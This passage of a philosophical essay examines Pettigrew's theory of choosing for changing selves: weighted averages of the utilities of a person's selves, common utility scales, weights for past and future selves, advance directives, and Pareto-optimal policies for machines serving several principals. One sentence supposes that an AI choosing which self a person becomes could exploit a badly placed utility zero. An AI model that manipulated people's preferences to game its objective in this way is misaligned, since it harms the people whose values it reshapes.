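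This looks like a serious defect in the second method, since it overrules a unanimous preference. Pettigrew replies that the agreement is superficial, because Isaak would much prefer Thai Garden if he expected the first menus, as Jeremy does. Pettigrew compares two rescuers who can block one of two flooding mine shafts. One is certain that all ten trapped miners are in shaft A, the other that they are in shaft B. Both think it best to block a shaft, although blocking neither would save nine of the ten. If their beliefs are averaged, blocking either shaft saves five miners in expectation, so blocking neither is clearly best. Pettigrew concludes that one should combine people's reasons, when they are available, rather than the verdicts those reasons led to. He also cites a 1995 theorem of Mongin's, which shows that in many cases where individuals differ in both beliefs and utilities, no expected-utility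 ranking respects all their unanimous preferences. In such cases, a group that insists on unanimity has to violate the standard axioms of rational preference.

For selves, he simplifies the method by using only the beliefs the person has now. Beliefs all aim at the truth, and a reasonable person's current beliefs already take into account what they know about their past and future opinions. Values have no such shared target. If you choose on behalf of a group, nobody can fairly complain that you relied on your best estimate of the facts, but they can complain if you relied on your own tastes. Pettigrew's rule is therefore to choose the option $a$ that maximises

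$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,u_i(a,s).$$

Here $P(s\mid a)$ is how likely the person now thinks state $s$ would be if they chose $a$. Each state includes a full history of the person's values, so uncertainty about one's later selves is part of the uncertainty about the world. The $u_i$ are the local utilities of the selves in that state, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1.

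Fernando is certain how his values will change, so he needs only the inner sum. Suppose his selves, excluding past ones, score the two uses of the money as follows.

| | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando now | 10 | 4 |
| Fernando retired | 3 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.5 | 6 |

With equal weights, he should opt in. If the retired self has weight $w$ and the present self has the rest, charity scores $10-7w$ and the children score $4+4w$. The scores are equal when $w=6/11$, or about 0.55, and above that he should keep the money for his children. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the decision. A modest change of scale can too, since doubling the retired self's utilities would put the children ahead by 10 to 8 with equal weights.

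Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule gives Fernando no practical guidance until he has chosen the weights, and that rationality as Pettigrew describes it hardly limits that choice. In the published book, Fernando's retired self wants the money for portraits of himself and his pets, which makes opting in look more attractive. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. With the labels in the table swapped, equal weights favor binding herself to the portraits, by 6.5 to 6. The formula takes no account of what the selves value, so anyone who thinks generosity deserves extra weight has to add that separately.

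### How finely to describe the possibilities

Matthias Hild found a further problem with averaging beliefs and utilities separately. Pettigrew illustrates it with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which could be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura gives the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that it is the kind they like, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. They should go if "seeing *Washington*" counts as a single outcome, because its average utility is 1, but they should stay at home if the two kinds of film count as separate outcomes, because each then has an average utility of −1.

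The rule for selves has the same weakness. Pettigrew describes someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child and whose later values will depend on what they learn about the child's personality. In his example, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, but adopting scores 0 once the description distinguishes an introverted child from an extroverted one.

His answer is to describe the possibilities so finely that no further detail would change any self's utilities. This makes the rule consistent, but anyone applying it must first list everything that any of their possible later selves might care about. People who can't predict how often they will go to the gym next month are unlikely to manage this for their whole lives, so in practice the result may still depend on which details they thought of.

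### Why an average

Pettigrew's main argument for combining the selves' utilities by a weighted average, rather than in some other way, relies on the principle that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. He calls this the principle of minimal mutilation.

For example, on a graph with the score for charity on one axis and the score for the children on the other, Fernando's present self is at (10, 4) and his retired self is at (3, 8). The point (5.8, 6.4) is a weighted average of the two, with 0.6 of the weight on the retired self, and it is closer to both selves than the compromise (5, 5). Its distance from the present self is 4.8 instead of 5.1, and its distance from the retired self is 3.2 instead of 3.6. Bruno de Finetti proved in general that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, another compromise is closer to every individual. No compromise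 is closer to every individual than a weighted average is, because any move away from a weighted average increases the distance from at least one individual.

The proof uses straight-line distance, which needs justification when applied to utilities, so Pettigrew derives it from five conditions. One is that adding an option that two selves score identically doesn't change the distance between them. The first four conditions also permit city-block distance, which adds up the differences option by option. By that measure, (5, 5) is 6 from Fernando's present self and 5 from his retired self. Those distances add up to 11, the full distance between the two selves, so no compromise can be closer to both than (5, 5) is. The argument for weighted averages therefore fails if distance is measured this way.

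Only the fifth condition excludes city-block distance. It requires that if two selves rank a pair of options the same way and one of them swaps its scores for the pair, the distance between the selves increases. City-block distance sometimes stays the same after such a swap. The condition is reasonable, but most people would probably find it less obvious than the conclusion it supports.

Weighted averages avoid Arrow's impossibility. If every self gives one outcome more utility than another, that outcome also has the higher average. No self is a dictator unless it has all the weight. The averages for two outcomes depend only on the selves' utilities for those two, as long as the weights don't depend on the utilities of other outcomes.

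### Selves who expect different things

Pettigrew's rule uses the current self's beliefs throughout. One could instead let each self judge the options by its own beliefs and look for a policy to which no alternative would be better for all of them. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, derived the form of such a policy for a machine that serves two principals, such as a household robot shared by a couple.

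Their starting point had appeared in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, and suppose the machine may choose between policies at random. Then a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises

$$w_1E_1[U_1]+w_2E_2[U_2]$$

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Each principal's expectation $E_j$ uses that principal's own beliefs. This looks like Harsanyi's formula, but the weights apply to the whole policy before the machine has observed anything. Desai and colleagues show that, once it has made observations $o$ after taking actions $a$, it must choose its next action to maximise

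$$w_1P_1(o\mid a)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o\mid a)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

The new factor $P_j(o\mid a)$ is the probability that principal $j$ gave to what the machine observed, so the principal whose predictions come true gains weight. If both principals have the same beliefs, the factors are equal and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

Suppose an adviser will spend a person's bonus on 1 September. The person's March self wants to travel, and their June self wants a new kitchen. Each scores the outcome at 30 if all the money goes on its own project, 20 if half does and 0 if none does. The March self thinks the probability of rain that day is 0.8, and the June self thinks it is 0.2. Neither project depends on the weather.

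Splitting the money evenly gives each self 20. The adviser could instead promise to spend it all on travel if it rains and all on the kitchen if it doesn't. The March and June selves would each expect 0.8 × 30 = 24. If they start with equal weights, rain raises the weight of the self who prefers travel to 0.8 and lowers the other's to 0.2. The weighted average is then 24 for travel, 20 for an even split and 6 for the kitchen. Dry weather reverses the weights, so the kitchen gets 24 and travel gets 6.

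No fixed weights could produce this policy if the adviser applied them after seeing the weather. A self with more than two thirds of the weight would get all the money, whatever the weather. If the weights were closer to equal, the adviser would always split the money evenly. At exactly two thirds the adviser could do either, but the self with less weight would never get more than half the money. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this for a similar case in which two people disagree about the colour of a cake.

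Desai and colleagues also tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. One principal believed that the agent's moves always succeeded and wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals. The other believed that a fifth of moves failed and wanted the agent to reach the second. The agent first headed for the second goal. After eight successful moves in a row, which the second principal would have thought only 17 per cent likely, it turned towards the first. In another run, the agent's first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

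Desai and colleagues describe all this as settling a bet. Two people may be happy to bet, but it is a poor way to look after one person. Suppose the true probability of rain on 1 September is $q$. The March self then gets $30q$ on average and the June self gets $30(1-q)$, for a total of 30, compared with 40 from an even split. If $q$ is one half, each gets 15 instead of 20. Both selves do worse than with an even split whenever $q$ is between one third and two thirds. They prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the weather, just as Isaak and Jeremy preferred the same restaurant because they disagreed about the menus. Mongin and Pivato explain that unless everyone shares the same probabilities, respecting unanimity before the facts are known conflicts with judging people's interests by how things turn out.

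The theorem also assumes a stable disagreement, in which each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind. Successive selves seldom disagree like this. If the June self has seen a better forecast, the March self would want the adviser to use it, and they would have nothing left to bet on. Critch and Russell hoped that nations would share a powerful AI system, instead of racing to build their own, if each expected to gain from its terms. The March self and the June self don't need a bet to persuade them to share, because they have to share a life anyway.

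A stable disagreement is possible if the earlier self expects the later one to reason badly. Suppose Alice now believes that fast food will damage her health, and expects that by June she will have talked herself out of this belief. If a blood test in June shows damage, her assistant has good reason to rely on the earlier Alice's view of the risks. Under the rule of Desai and colleagues, the assistant would also give less weight to what the later Alice wants from her life, which the test gives it no reason to do.

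## Putting the selves' utilities on one scale

With equal weights, Fernando's two selves favoured charity over his children by 6.5 to 6. That result depends on a point of utility being the same amount for both selves, which the usual way of measuring utility does not guarantee.

Pettigrew sets out the usual way, which relies on gambles. Take the outcomes that a self likes least and most, and give them any two numbers $a$ and $b$, with $a<b$. For any other outcome $o$, find the probability $p$ at which the self is indifferent between having $o$ for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Then

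$$u(o)=(1-p)a+pb.$$

If $p$ is 0.7, the outcome scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 40 on a scale from −100 to 100. The self's attitudes determine $p$, but whoever does the measuring chooses $a$ and $b$, which set the zero and the unit. So $ku+c$ describes a self as well as $u$ does, for any positive $k$ and any $c$.

The choice of $k$ can change which option has the larger sum across selves, as it did when doubling the retired Fernando's utilities put the children ahead. If we multiply the retired Fernando's utilities by $k$, charity gets a total of $10+3k$ and the children get $4+8k$, so charity wins only if $k$ is below 1.2. Multiplying his weight by $k$ would have had the same effect. Saying that two selves count equally therefore means nothing until someone has said what a unit of utility is for each of them.

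### Giving every self the same top and bottom

The simplest proposal gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. Its defenders may argue that this follows from the meaning of utility, since nothing could be worse for anyone than their worst outcome.

Suppose the two uses of the pension are the only outcomes on the scale. The present Fernando then assigns a utility of 1 to charity and 0 to the children, the retired Fernando does the reverse, and the options tie if both selves have equal weight. The present self's preference was slightly stronger before rescaling, at 6 points to the retired self's 5, but when two selves disagree about only two options, this method erases such differences and amounts to a vote.

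Adding more outcomes to the scale lets it reflect strength of preference again, but the result then depends on what each self can imagine. Pettigrew describes Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrifying ways for life to go. Each new worst outcome is scored 0, which raises the scores of the outcomes above it, so lemon ice cream gains utility because Michael has imagined something worse.

The same thing could decide Fernando's case. Suppose his retired self starts to dread destitution, which would score −7 on the scale where charity scored 3 and the children 8. Rescaling those scores to run from 0 to 1 gives charity 2/3 and the children 1. If the present self's scores stay at 1 and 0, charity wins on average by 5/6 to 1/2, and the retired self loses because he dreads something that neither option would bring about.

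People who suffer a calamity often report about the same well-being soon afterwards as before. Pettigrew mentions the possible explanation that they have learned how bad life can get and stretched their rating scale to fit. He replies that this would explain the numbers they report but wouldn't show that they value their new situation as much as the old one.

### Anchoring on what stays the same

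Two fixed points are enough to align two temperature scales. In 2006 the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested finding such points for moral theories, so that a person who is unsure which theory is true can average their valuations. For example, theories of rights may differ on how bad various violations are but match on outcomes that involve none.

Pettigrew tries this with Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation work. She now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but if she joins the police she will come to rate them at 10 and 1. Her taste in ice cream will not change, so it looks like a good anchor. Suppose chocolate adds 2 to any life she might lead and vanilla adds 1.

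The difficulty is that she always eats ice cream as part of some life. If she currently thinks the two careers equally likely, the prospect of eating chocolate ice cream is worth the average of 5 and 7, which is 6. Once she is an officer, she knows which job she has, so the same prospect is worth 10 + 2 = 12. Its value has doubled, although she likes chocolate no more than before.

In any given life, however, chocolate's utility exceeds vanilla's by 1, both before and after she joins the police. This gives the two selves a common unit, but it doesn't determine either one's zero point.

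### When a common unit is enough

Whether the missing zero matters depends on whether the choice affects which selves exist. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the weight that self $i$ gets under option $x$, or 0 if the self doesn't exist under that option. The value of $x$ is

$$V(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,u_i(x).$$

Now add a constant $c$ to all of self $j$'s utilities, and write $V'$ for the new values. The comparison between options $x$ and $y$ becomes

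$$V'(x)-V'(y)=V(x)-V(y)+c\,[\alpha_j(x)-\alpha_j(y)].$$

If the same selves exist under both options, with the same weights, the bracket is zero and the constant drops out. Adding 100 to the retired Fernando's utilities raises the two averages from 6.5 and 6 to 56.5 and 56, and charity still leads by half a point. So when the selves and their weights are fixed, a weighted sum requires only a common unit. The same reasoning applies when the outcome is uncertain, with each self's expected weight in the bracket.

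If self $j$ exists only under $x$, the bracket equals $\alpha_j(x)$, and a large enough $c$ with the right sign will reverse any strict ranking. For example, suppose Aneri's present self and one later self have equal weights, and her values will not change if she goes into conservation.

| | Aneri now | Aneri later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Police | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
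| Police, with 4 subtracted from the officer's utilities | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The last two rows describe the same officer. She would accept the same gambles on either scale, and her utility for chocolate would still be 1 higher than for vanilla. Yet Aneri should join the police on one scale and not on the other. Aneri therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit. The same problem arises if a self exists under both options but the choice changes its weight.

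Averaging the selves' utilities requires only a zero that all the selves share, and that zero can be anywhere on the scale. If the weights add up to 1 under every option, moving everyone's zero together changes every average equally. Someone who uses totals must also say which level of utility really is zero, because adding $c$ to every self's utility adds $3c$ to an option with three selves but $2c$ to an option with two.

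Carroll and colleagues add together scores from a man before and after an AI influences him, −100 from the earlier self and scores of 100 from the later one. This addition relies on the two selves' scores having a common zero. An AI that chooses which self will exist could exploit a badly placed zero.

### Matching a change against a gap

Pettigrew's own method fixes both the zero and the unit. A person compares how much their opinion of one outcome has changed over time with the gap between two outcomes at a single time. Suppose Aneri's present self rates police work at 3 and unemployment at −4, a gap of 7. If her regard for police work later rises by the same amount, her future self as a police officer rates it at 3 + 7 = 10. A similar judgement about conservation work gives a second point on the officer's scale, and two points are enough to fix the whole scale.

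He considers this a reasonable thing to ask because people only have to compare differences, without introspecting the absolute intensity of a desire. Aneri can test the gap between police work and unemployment by asking herself which gambles she would accept. But the rise in her regard for police work is a difference between two selves, and no gamble that either self could take would reveal its size. To judge it, the officer has to remember how strongly she used to feel.

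Aneri must also decide before the officer exists. She can try to predict what the officer will say, or ask serving officers how much their feelings changed. If she asks them, she has to compare her utilities with other people's, which is the problem that comparing selves within one life seemed to avoid.

Still, Aneri may not need much precision. With equal weights, police work wins if the officer rates it above 7, a rise of more than 4. Aneri now sees a gap of 2 between the two jobs, so she only has to judge whether her regard for police work would rise by more than twice that.

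### Asking which self one would rather be

Economists' best-known method goes back to Harsanyi, who published a paper on welfare economics with variable tastes in 1953, two years before his theorem on weighted sums. According to *The Homeless Observer* (2010), his early work on comparing utilities focused on empathetic understanding, and he later moved towards the more distant perspective of game theory.

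In the method Adler (2014) describes in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, a spectator imagines being each of various people and ranks the lives they might lead, as well as lotteries over those lives. A single utility function represents all her rankings, so everyone's utilities are on one scale, with the same zero and unit. To compare her selves this way, Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self doing conservation work or the officer doing police work, and what gambles between the two she would accept.

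When Aneri imagines being the officer, she has to rank the officer's options as the officer would, but this condition only governs comparisons among those options. If $u$ represents what the officer wants, so does $ku+c$ for any positive $k$, and a spectator could use either function and still respect the officer's preferences. One spectator could therefore rate the officer's life at 10 and another at 6 without either misunderstanding her. Harsanyi avoided this problem by supposing that all spectators would rank the lives alike, but a person's selves may well rank them differently. Aneri, who values self-direction, might rate being a contented officer much lower than the officer would.

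Even a spectator who tried to set her own values aside might be unable to imagine the other life. Pettigrew asks whether he could tell which would be worse, losing his job now or being a parent whose child loses theirs. If Paul is right about parenthood, Pettigrew couldn't tell without having been a parent.

### Improvement without a common scale

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to do without comparisons between differing tastes. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he likens preferences that depend on a person's circumstances to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. Such a rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

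In von Weizsäcker's model, a person's tastes gradually adjust to what they consume, and he treats utilities under different tastes as not comparable. He first worked out the model in 1971 for a consumer of two goods, and *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) extended it to any number of goods. Preferences are *adaptive* if getting used to something never makes a person like it less in comparison with the alternatives. For example, someone might prefer whichever of A and B they are used to.

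To rank A and B anyway, he looks for a path from one to the other where each step is an improvement by the tastes the person has when they take it. Imagine someone who drinks cheap tea with two sugars. They would refuse a fine tea with none, but they would accept a better tea with one sugar. Once used to that, they prefer the fine tea without sugar, and once used to the fine tea, they never want to go back. The fine tea then counts as better than the cheap one, despite the person's original tastes.

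This only works if improvements never lead back to where they began. Someone who always tires of what they have could switch between tea and coffee forever, improving every time. Von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences rule out such circles under some further conditions, such as continuity. Then there is a function $V$ for which $V(y)>V(x)$ exactly when a person used to $x$ can reach $y$ by a path of improvements.

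The function ranks options but doesn't measure how much better one is than another for any self, so it can't supply the utilities for a weighted average. It also depends on small steps, which are always possible in the model because quantities of goods can change by any amount. Aneri, however, may have to change careers in a single jump that her present values oppose. A series of agreeable steps also doesn't always lead somewhere better. Alice might slide from healthy food to fast food through small changes, each of which she liked at the time.

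In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster attacks the use of adapted preferences more generally. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Anyone who judges by preferences must conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without, yet he dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them. If preferences adapted without limit, anything anyone did would satisfy them, so a rule to satisfy preferences would give no guidance.

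Von Weizsäcker has a partial answer. His ordering depends on which situations people would leave for which others, so being used to a situation doesn't by itself rank it high. But one of his conditions is non-satiation, which usually means that people always welcome more of any good, and a fox who turns down free grapes doesn't meet it. A common scale wouldn't answer Elster either. The fox might be exactly as content without the grapes as he would have been with them, but Elster objects to how he came to be content.

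### Within one life and between people

Memory is the main reason to expect comparisons to be easier within a life. People say they enjoy playing the piano more than they did as teenagers, or that they became happier after leaving a job. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) treats any two states of mind as different people when comparing well-being, so he counts these as comparisons between people. Everyone makes them, which he takes as evidence that comparisons between separate individuals are possible too.

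He also points to saving, arguing that people save because they expect the money to do their later selves more good. This is weaker evidence, because someone who saves little may expect to enjoy money less in old age or may care less about that time of life, and we can't tell from the amount they save how much each contributes.

Having the same body also helps. If sugar and toothache affect a person in much the same way at 30 and at 50, the difference between how good one feels and how bad the other feels gives the two selves something like a common unit. This helps most with fixed selves, who need only a unit. It helps less with setting a zero, because a person's standards for a good life can change while their senses stay the same. For example, someone who rates their life seven out of ten both before and after an accident may value it as much as ever, or may now mean something different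 by seven.

Neighbouring selves also tend to be alike. Pivato assumes that each person can compare accurately only among minds close to their own, and shows how to build comparisons between distant minds out of these. The method seems well suited to a single life, since each year's self could compare itself with the previous year's. But errors can accumulate. If every self overstates its unit by 2 per cent relative to the year before, the unit is too large by a factor of 2.2 after 40 years.

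Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Pivato recalls Amartya Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, which nobody needs an exact scale to answer. Sen proposed allowing a range of exchange rates between people's utilities and accepting only the rankings that hold throughout the range. If Fernando is confident that $k$, the multiplier for his retired self's utilities, lies between 0.8 and 1.1, charity ranks highest at every value in that range. If he can say only that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 2, this method gives him no answer.

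Comparing utilities within a life is therefore probably easier than comparing them between people when the selves differ little, as they do from one year to the next. This advantage shrinks when values change a great deal, which is when people most need a common scale. An officer with ten years' service might find it easier to compare her satisfactions with a colleague's than with those of her earlier self, who was hesitating between two jobs.

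## How much weight past and future selves should get

Even when his two selves' utilities are on one scale, Fernando has to decide how much weight to give each self. The few limits Pettigrew accepts on these weights are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Beyond those limits, he offers considerations that a person might reasonably take into account.

### Equal weight for every time

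The case for equal weight goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares people who favour nearer pleasures with people who think an object is small because it is far away. On this view, the timing of a pleasure is no reason to prefer it. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, observes that even people who reject self-interest as a guide to life usually accept its claim that timing doesn't matter.

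Uncertainty about survival is a good reason to prefer earlier pleasures, but it explains little of what people do. Pettigrew imagines preferring one block of chocolate today to two in a week. If the risk of dying were his only reason, he would have to believe he had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

These arguments concern when good things happen. Bricker extends them to preferences, weighting those of past, present and future selves by how strong they are and how long the person holds them. He describes a man who achieves everything he set out in his youth to do, but in old age thinks it was all worthless. The man's life would have gone better if he had satisfied both his earlier and his later self, and worse if he had satisfied neither. Weighting by duration changes Fernando's calculation. If he will want to give to charity for 30 years and then prefer his children for 15,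 his present values get two thirds of the weight, and charity wins by about 7.7 to 5.3 instead of 6.5 to 6.

One of Pettigrew's two objections to equal weights is that they can make a person's decisions seem to come from a stranger. The self a person will be in fifty years may share few of their present memories, beliefs or values, yet it would count as much as their present self. The philosopher Peter Railton described a similar alienation in people who try to live as utilitarians. A utilitarian can reply that morality is supposed to take people beyond their own point of view, but Pettigrew sees no reason why a theory of rational choice should do so. His objection has less force when a trustee or carer is deciding for someone else, because the decider's own point of view isn't supposed to count.

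The other objection is that equal weights make it too easy to give up one's values. Someone in an oppressive society, with one past, one present and one future self, could either campaign for change or train themselves to approve of the oppression. If they campaign, things improve slightly and all three selves rate the outcome at 5. If they train themselves to approve, the past and present selves rate the outcome at 4 and the converted future self rates it at 8. The averages are 5 and 5.33, so conversion scores higher under equal weights. Refusing to count selves with wicked values would not help in milder cases, where people merely sell out.

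### The present self and those close to it

At the other extreme is the view that only the present self counts. The New York Review of Books's review of *Reasons and Persons* describes the "present-aim theory", according to which it is rational for people to do whatever best achieves their current aims. Parfit's book argues for taking this theory seriously on the grounds that believers in self-interest, who ask why they should give weight to other people's aims, can equally be asked why they should give weight now to aims they don't have now. The theory allows people to care about their later selves, but only as much as they happen to. If Aneri didn't care at all how she would feel after ten years in the police, the theory would give her no reason to find out.

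Parfit also offered a position between these extremes. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he calls a person's earlier and later selves *connected* to the extent that direct links of memory, character and intention hold between them. Continuity requires only a chain of such links. If you have forgotten a day twenty years ago, but on every day since then you remembered the day before, you have continuity of memory with that day without a direct connection to it.

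Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, quotes Parfit's conclusion that it can be rational to care less about the distant future, because connectedness, one of the relations that give people a special reason to care about their own future, usually weakens over time. On this view, a distant self who had hardly changed would count almost as much as tomorrow's, so the discount is for weaker connectedness rather than for distance in time. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, goes further, arguing that what he calls Classical Prudence is indefensible if personal identity just consists in facts such as connectedness. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, still finds it surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time should be rational and others not.

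Pettigrew applies Parfit's idea to the weights and adds that selves are also connected by the values they share. He suggests giving a self less weight the more its utilities differ from the present self's, comparing them only on the possibilities that matter to the decision. This is meant to stop later selves with extreme utilities from determining the decision. Fernando's retired self prefers his children to charity by 5 points. If he came to prefer them by 50, any fixed weight above about 0.11 would let him prevail. On Pettigrew's proposal, his weight would shrink as his preference grew, but it would have to shrink quickly enough to stop him from prevailing.

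The proposal has a problem that Pettigrew doesn't discuss. Adding a third option can change how far apart two selves' values are, and so change their weights. The ranking of the first two options may then depend on the third, which weighted averages were supposed to prevent.

### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known example of a change in values, a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to agree, even if he later asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as somebody else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

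A person who has received a promise can usually release the one who made it, but addiction is an exception. If you have promised never to give a friend cigarettes, the friend can't release you by begging for one, because the craving clouds their judgement. The middle-aged nobleman is thinking clearly, but Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and in a sense that man no longer exists.

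The nobleman may remember his youth well, so the break between his selves has to come from a change in his values. This is why Pettigrew uses the case to support weighting selves by how similar their values are. But sympathy for the peasants may be influencing readers' judgements. Suppose a young conservative made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and then became a socialist. By the same reasoning she would be just as bound, though many readers would probably want her to give in. The story also concerns what the wife owes each of her husband's selves, and it leaves open what the older man owes the younger.

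### What later selves owe to earlier ones

Many philosophers think a person owes his past self nothing. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to let what they wanted ten years ago influence what they do for themselves now. Parfit once wanted above all to be a poet, and Richard Hare as a small boy wanted to be an engine driver. Neither seems to have had much reason to change careers because of those earlier wishes.

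Some of these old wishes were conditional on the person still having them later. Bricker describes ordering a large dinner and wanting dessert afterwards, but only if he still wants it then. If he is too full by then, skipping dessert frustrates nobody. Other wishes are unconditional, as with Bricker's writer, who has devoted his life to producing a masterpiece and winning posthumous fame. As he is dying, he stops caring about fame and would rather not send off the manuscript. His younger self would have refused to leave the decision to him, so the two selves do disagree. Parfit's wish to be a poet was also unconditional, and so is Bykvist's wish to be honest even in a future in which he has become dishonest. Bricker's theory counts such wishes, though he mentions an alternative, "future-directed prudence", that ignores the past.

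Pettigrew argues that past selves sometimes have a claim because of what they gave up. He begins with Roshni, whose late grandmother neglected her own interests for years to give her a good education. Roshni is slightly inclined not to go to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to. Nobody would think it unreasonable if her grandmother's wish led her to go. Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who spent her youth practising music instead of seeing her friends, and studying so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics. Her earlier selves' work has earned her a university place, and Pettigrew thinks she should give their love of music some weight when she decides whether to take the place or join a band.

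Under Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle, a self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight, and the weight increases with the size of the sacrifice. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles on the grounds that people can't throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. He also compares a person's selves to a group of captives who take turns making all the decisions. Whoever is in charge should consider what the others want, whether or not those others have made any sacrifices.

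People might exploit the principle by doing others favours to put them in their debt. Pettigrew therefore says that an action counts as a sacrifice only if the person neither expects nor intends to get something back. For example, Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice in teaching her if the aim was to let Roshni choose for herself, but not if it was to get her to go to university.

This condition weakens the principle considerably. Blandine presumably practised because she wanted to become a musician, in which case her later self owes her earlier self nothing for it. If she practised only to have a good choice of careers, her later self should give her earlier preferences some weight, but either career would fulfil the purpose of the sacrifice.

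### Dementia and advance directives

In an advance directive, or living will, people set out how they want to be treated if they reach a certain stage of an illness. A lifelong vegetarian might ask never to be given meat, and a committed atheist might refuse religious rites. Years later, with advanced dementia, the vegetarian might ask for a sausage, or the atheist for a priest.

The weightings give different answers. If every year counts equally, someone with dementia who was a vegetarian for fifty years and has wanted meat for two should not get it, unless the new wish is more than 25 times as strong. If only the present self counts, they should get it. Weighting by connectedness gives no definite answer, because the self who signed the directive and the self now asking for meat are equally remote from each other, and a carer has no obvious reason to take the signer's side.

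In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) asks why the earlier self should prevail. Past sacrifices may help explain why someone shouldn't disinherit their family in favour of a charity that a carer has just mentioned, since their earlier selves built up the estate. Past sacrifices help less with the vegetarian, who gave up some pleasure, and the atheist, who gave up some comfort, because it isn't clear that this obliges a later self to do the same.

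Pettigrew suggests separating beliefs from desires. Dementia can make people worse at predicting the results of their choices, and carers can help them with that. He sees much less reason to think that their desires become less legitimate. He has helped run a club for adults with cognitive disabilities for twenty years, and he says that carers there are rarely tempted to overrule what members want. He thinks people treat dementia differently because they compare the person with an earlier self. A retired lawyer who used to love fine food and art galleries may now enjoy colouring and dancing. The lawyer may be paying more attention to things that were always worth enjoying, so these pleasures need not be dismissed as adaptations to a smaller life.

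This is a good reason not to treat the later self as a damaged copy of the earlier one. But the club's members never had an earlier self who signed a directive, so the comparison can't show how much weight the directive should have.

Beliefs and desires may also be hard to tell apart in practice. The vegetarian may have forgotten how farms treat animals, or may remember and no longer care. A carer could gently remind them and see whether they still want the sausage. If they do, their values have probably changed, and the two selves really disagree. If they change their mind but forget the reminder before dinner, the carer has some reason to follow the directive, because the person still seems to share the values behind it when they know the facts.

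### When each self sets its own weights

Any rule that favours the present self will favour a different self later. For example, if whichever of Fernando's two selves is deciding gets 0.7 of the weight and the other gets 0.3, the weights swap when the other self decides.

| Who is deciding | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Fernando now | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Fernando retired | 5.1 | 6.8 |

Both selves follow the same rule and take each other's wishes into account, yet they still disagree about the money. The weights were supposed to settle this conflict, but now the two selves disagree about what the weights should be. The present Fernando can get his way only because the pension scheme lets him bind his later self.

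Fixing the weights for life would prevent this reversal. Pettigrew thinks the only really principled way to fix them is to make them equal, which brings back the problems of alienation and selling out. Permanently giving the younger Fernando a weight of 0.7 would be just as consistent, but the retired Fernando could reasonably ask why his younger self should count for more.

### Averaging a patient self and an impatient one

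Even fixed weights can produce reversals if the selves differ in patience. Suppose a trustee manages payments for someone and gives equal weight to two of that person's selves. One self multiplies a payment's value by 0.9 for each year of delay, and the other multiplies it by 0.5.

| Delay | Patient self | Impatient self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One year | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
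| Two years | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The trustee prefers 10 now to 14 next year, because 14 × 0.7 is 9.8. But they prefer 14 in two years to 10 in one year, by 7.42 to 7. If they wait a year and use the same table again, they will switch to the 10. The patient self always prefers the 14 and the impatient self always prefers the 10, so neither is present-biased. The trustee seems present-biased because the impatient self cares so little about distant payments that the patient self largely determines how the trustee ranks them.

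*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2018) summarises two relevant results. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that when people with different discount rates evaluate a stream of consumption they all share, any collective utility function that respects Pareto improvements must either make one of them a dictator or be inconsistent over time, in the form of present bias. Stéphane Zuber proved that a group that respects Pareto improvements can have steady discounting, which avoids this inconsistency, only if all its members discount exponentially at the same rate. Both theorems also apply to one person's successive selves if each self has a view about the same future payments.

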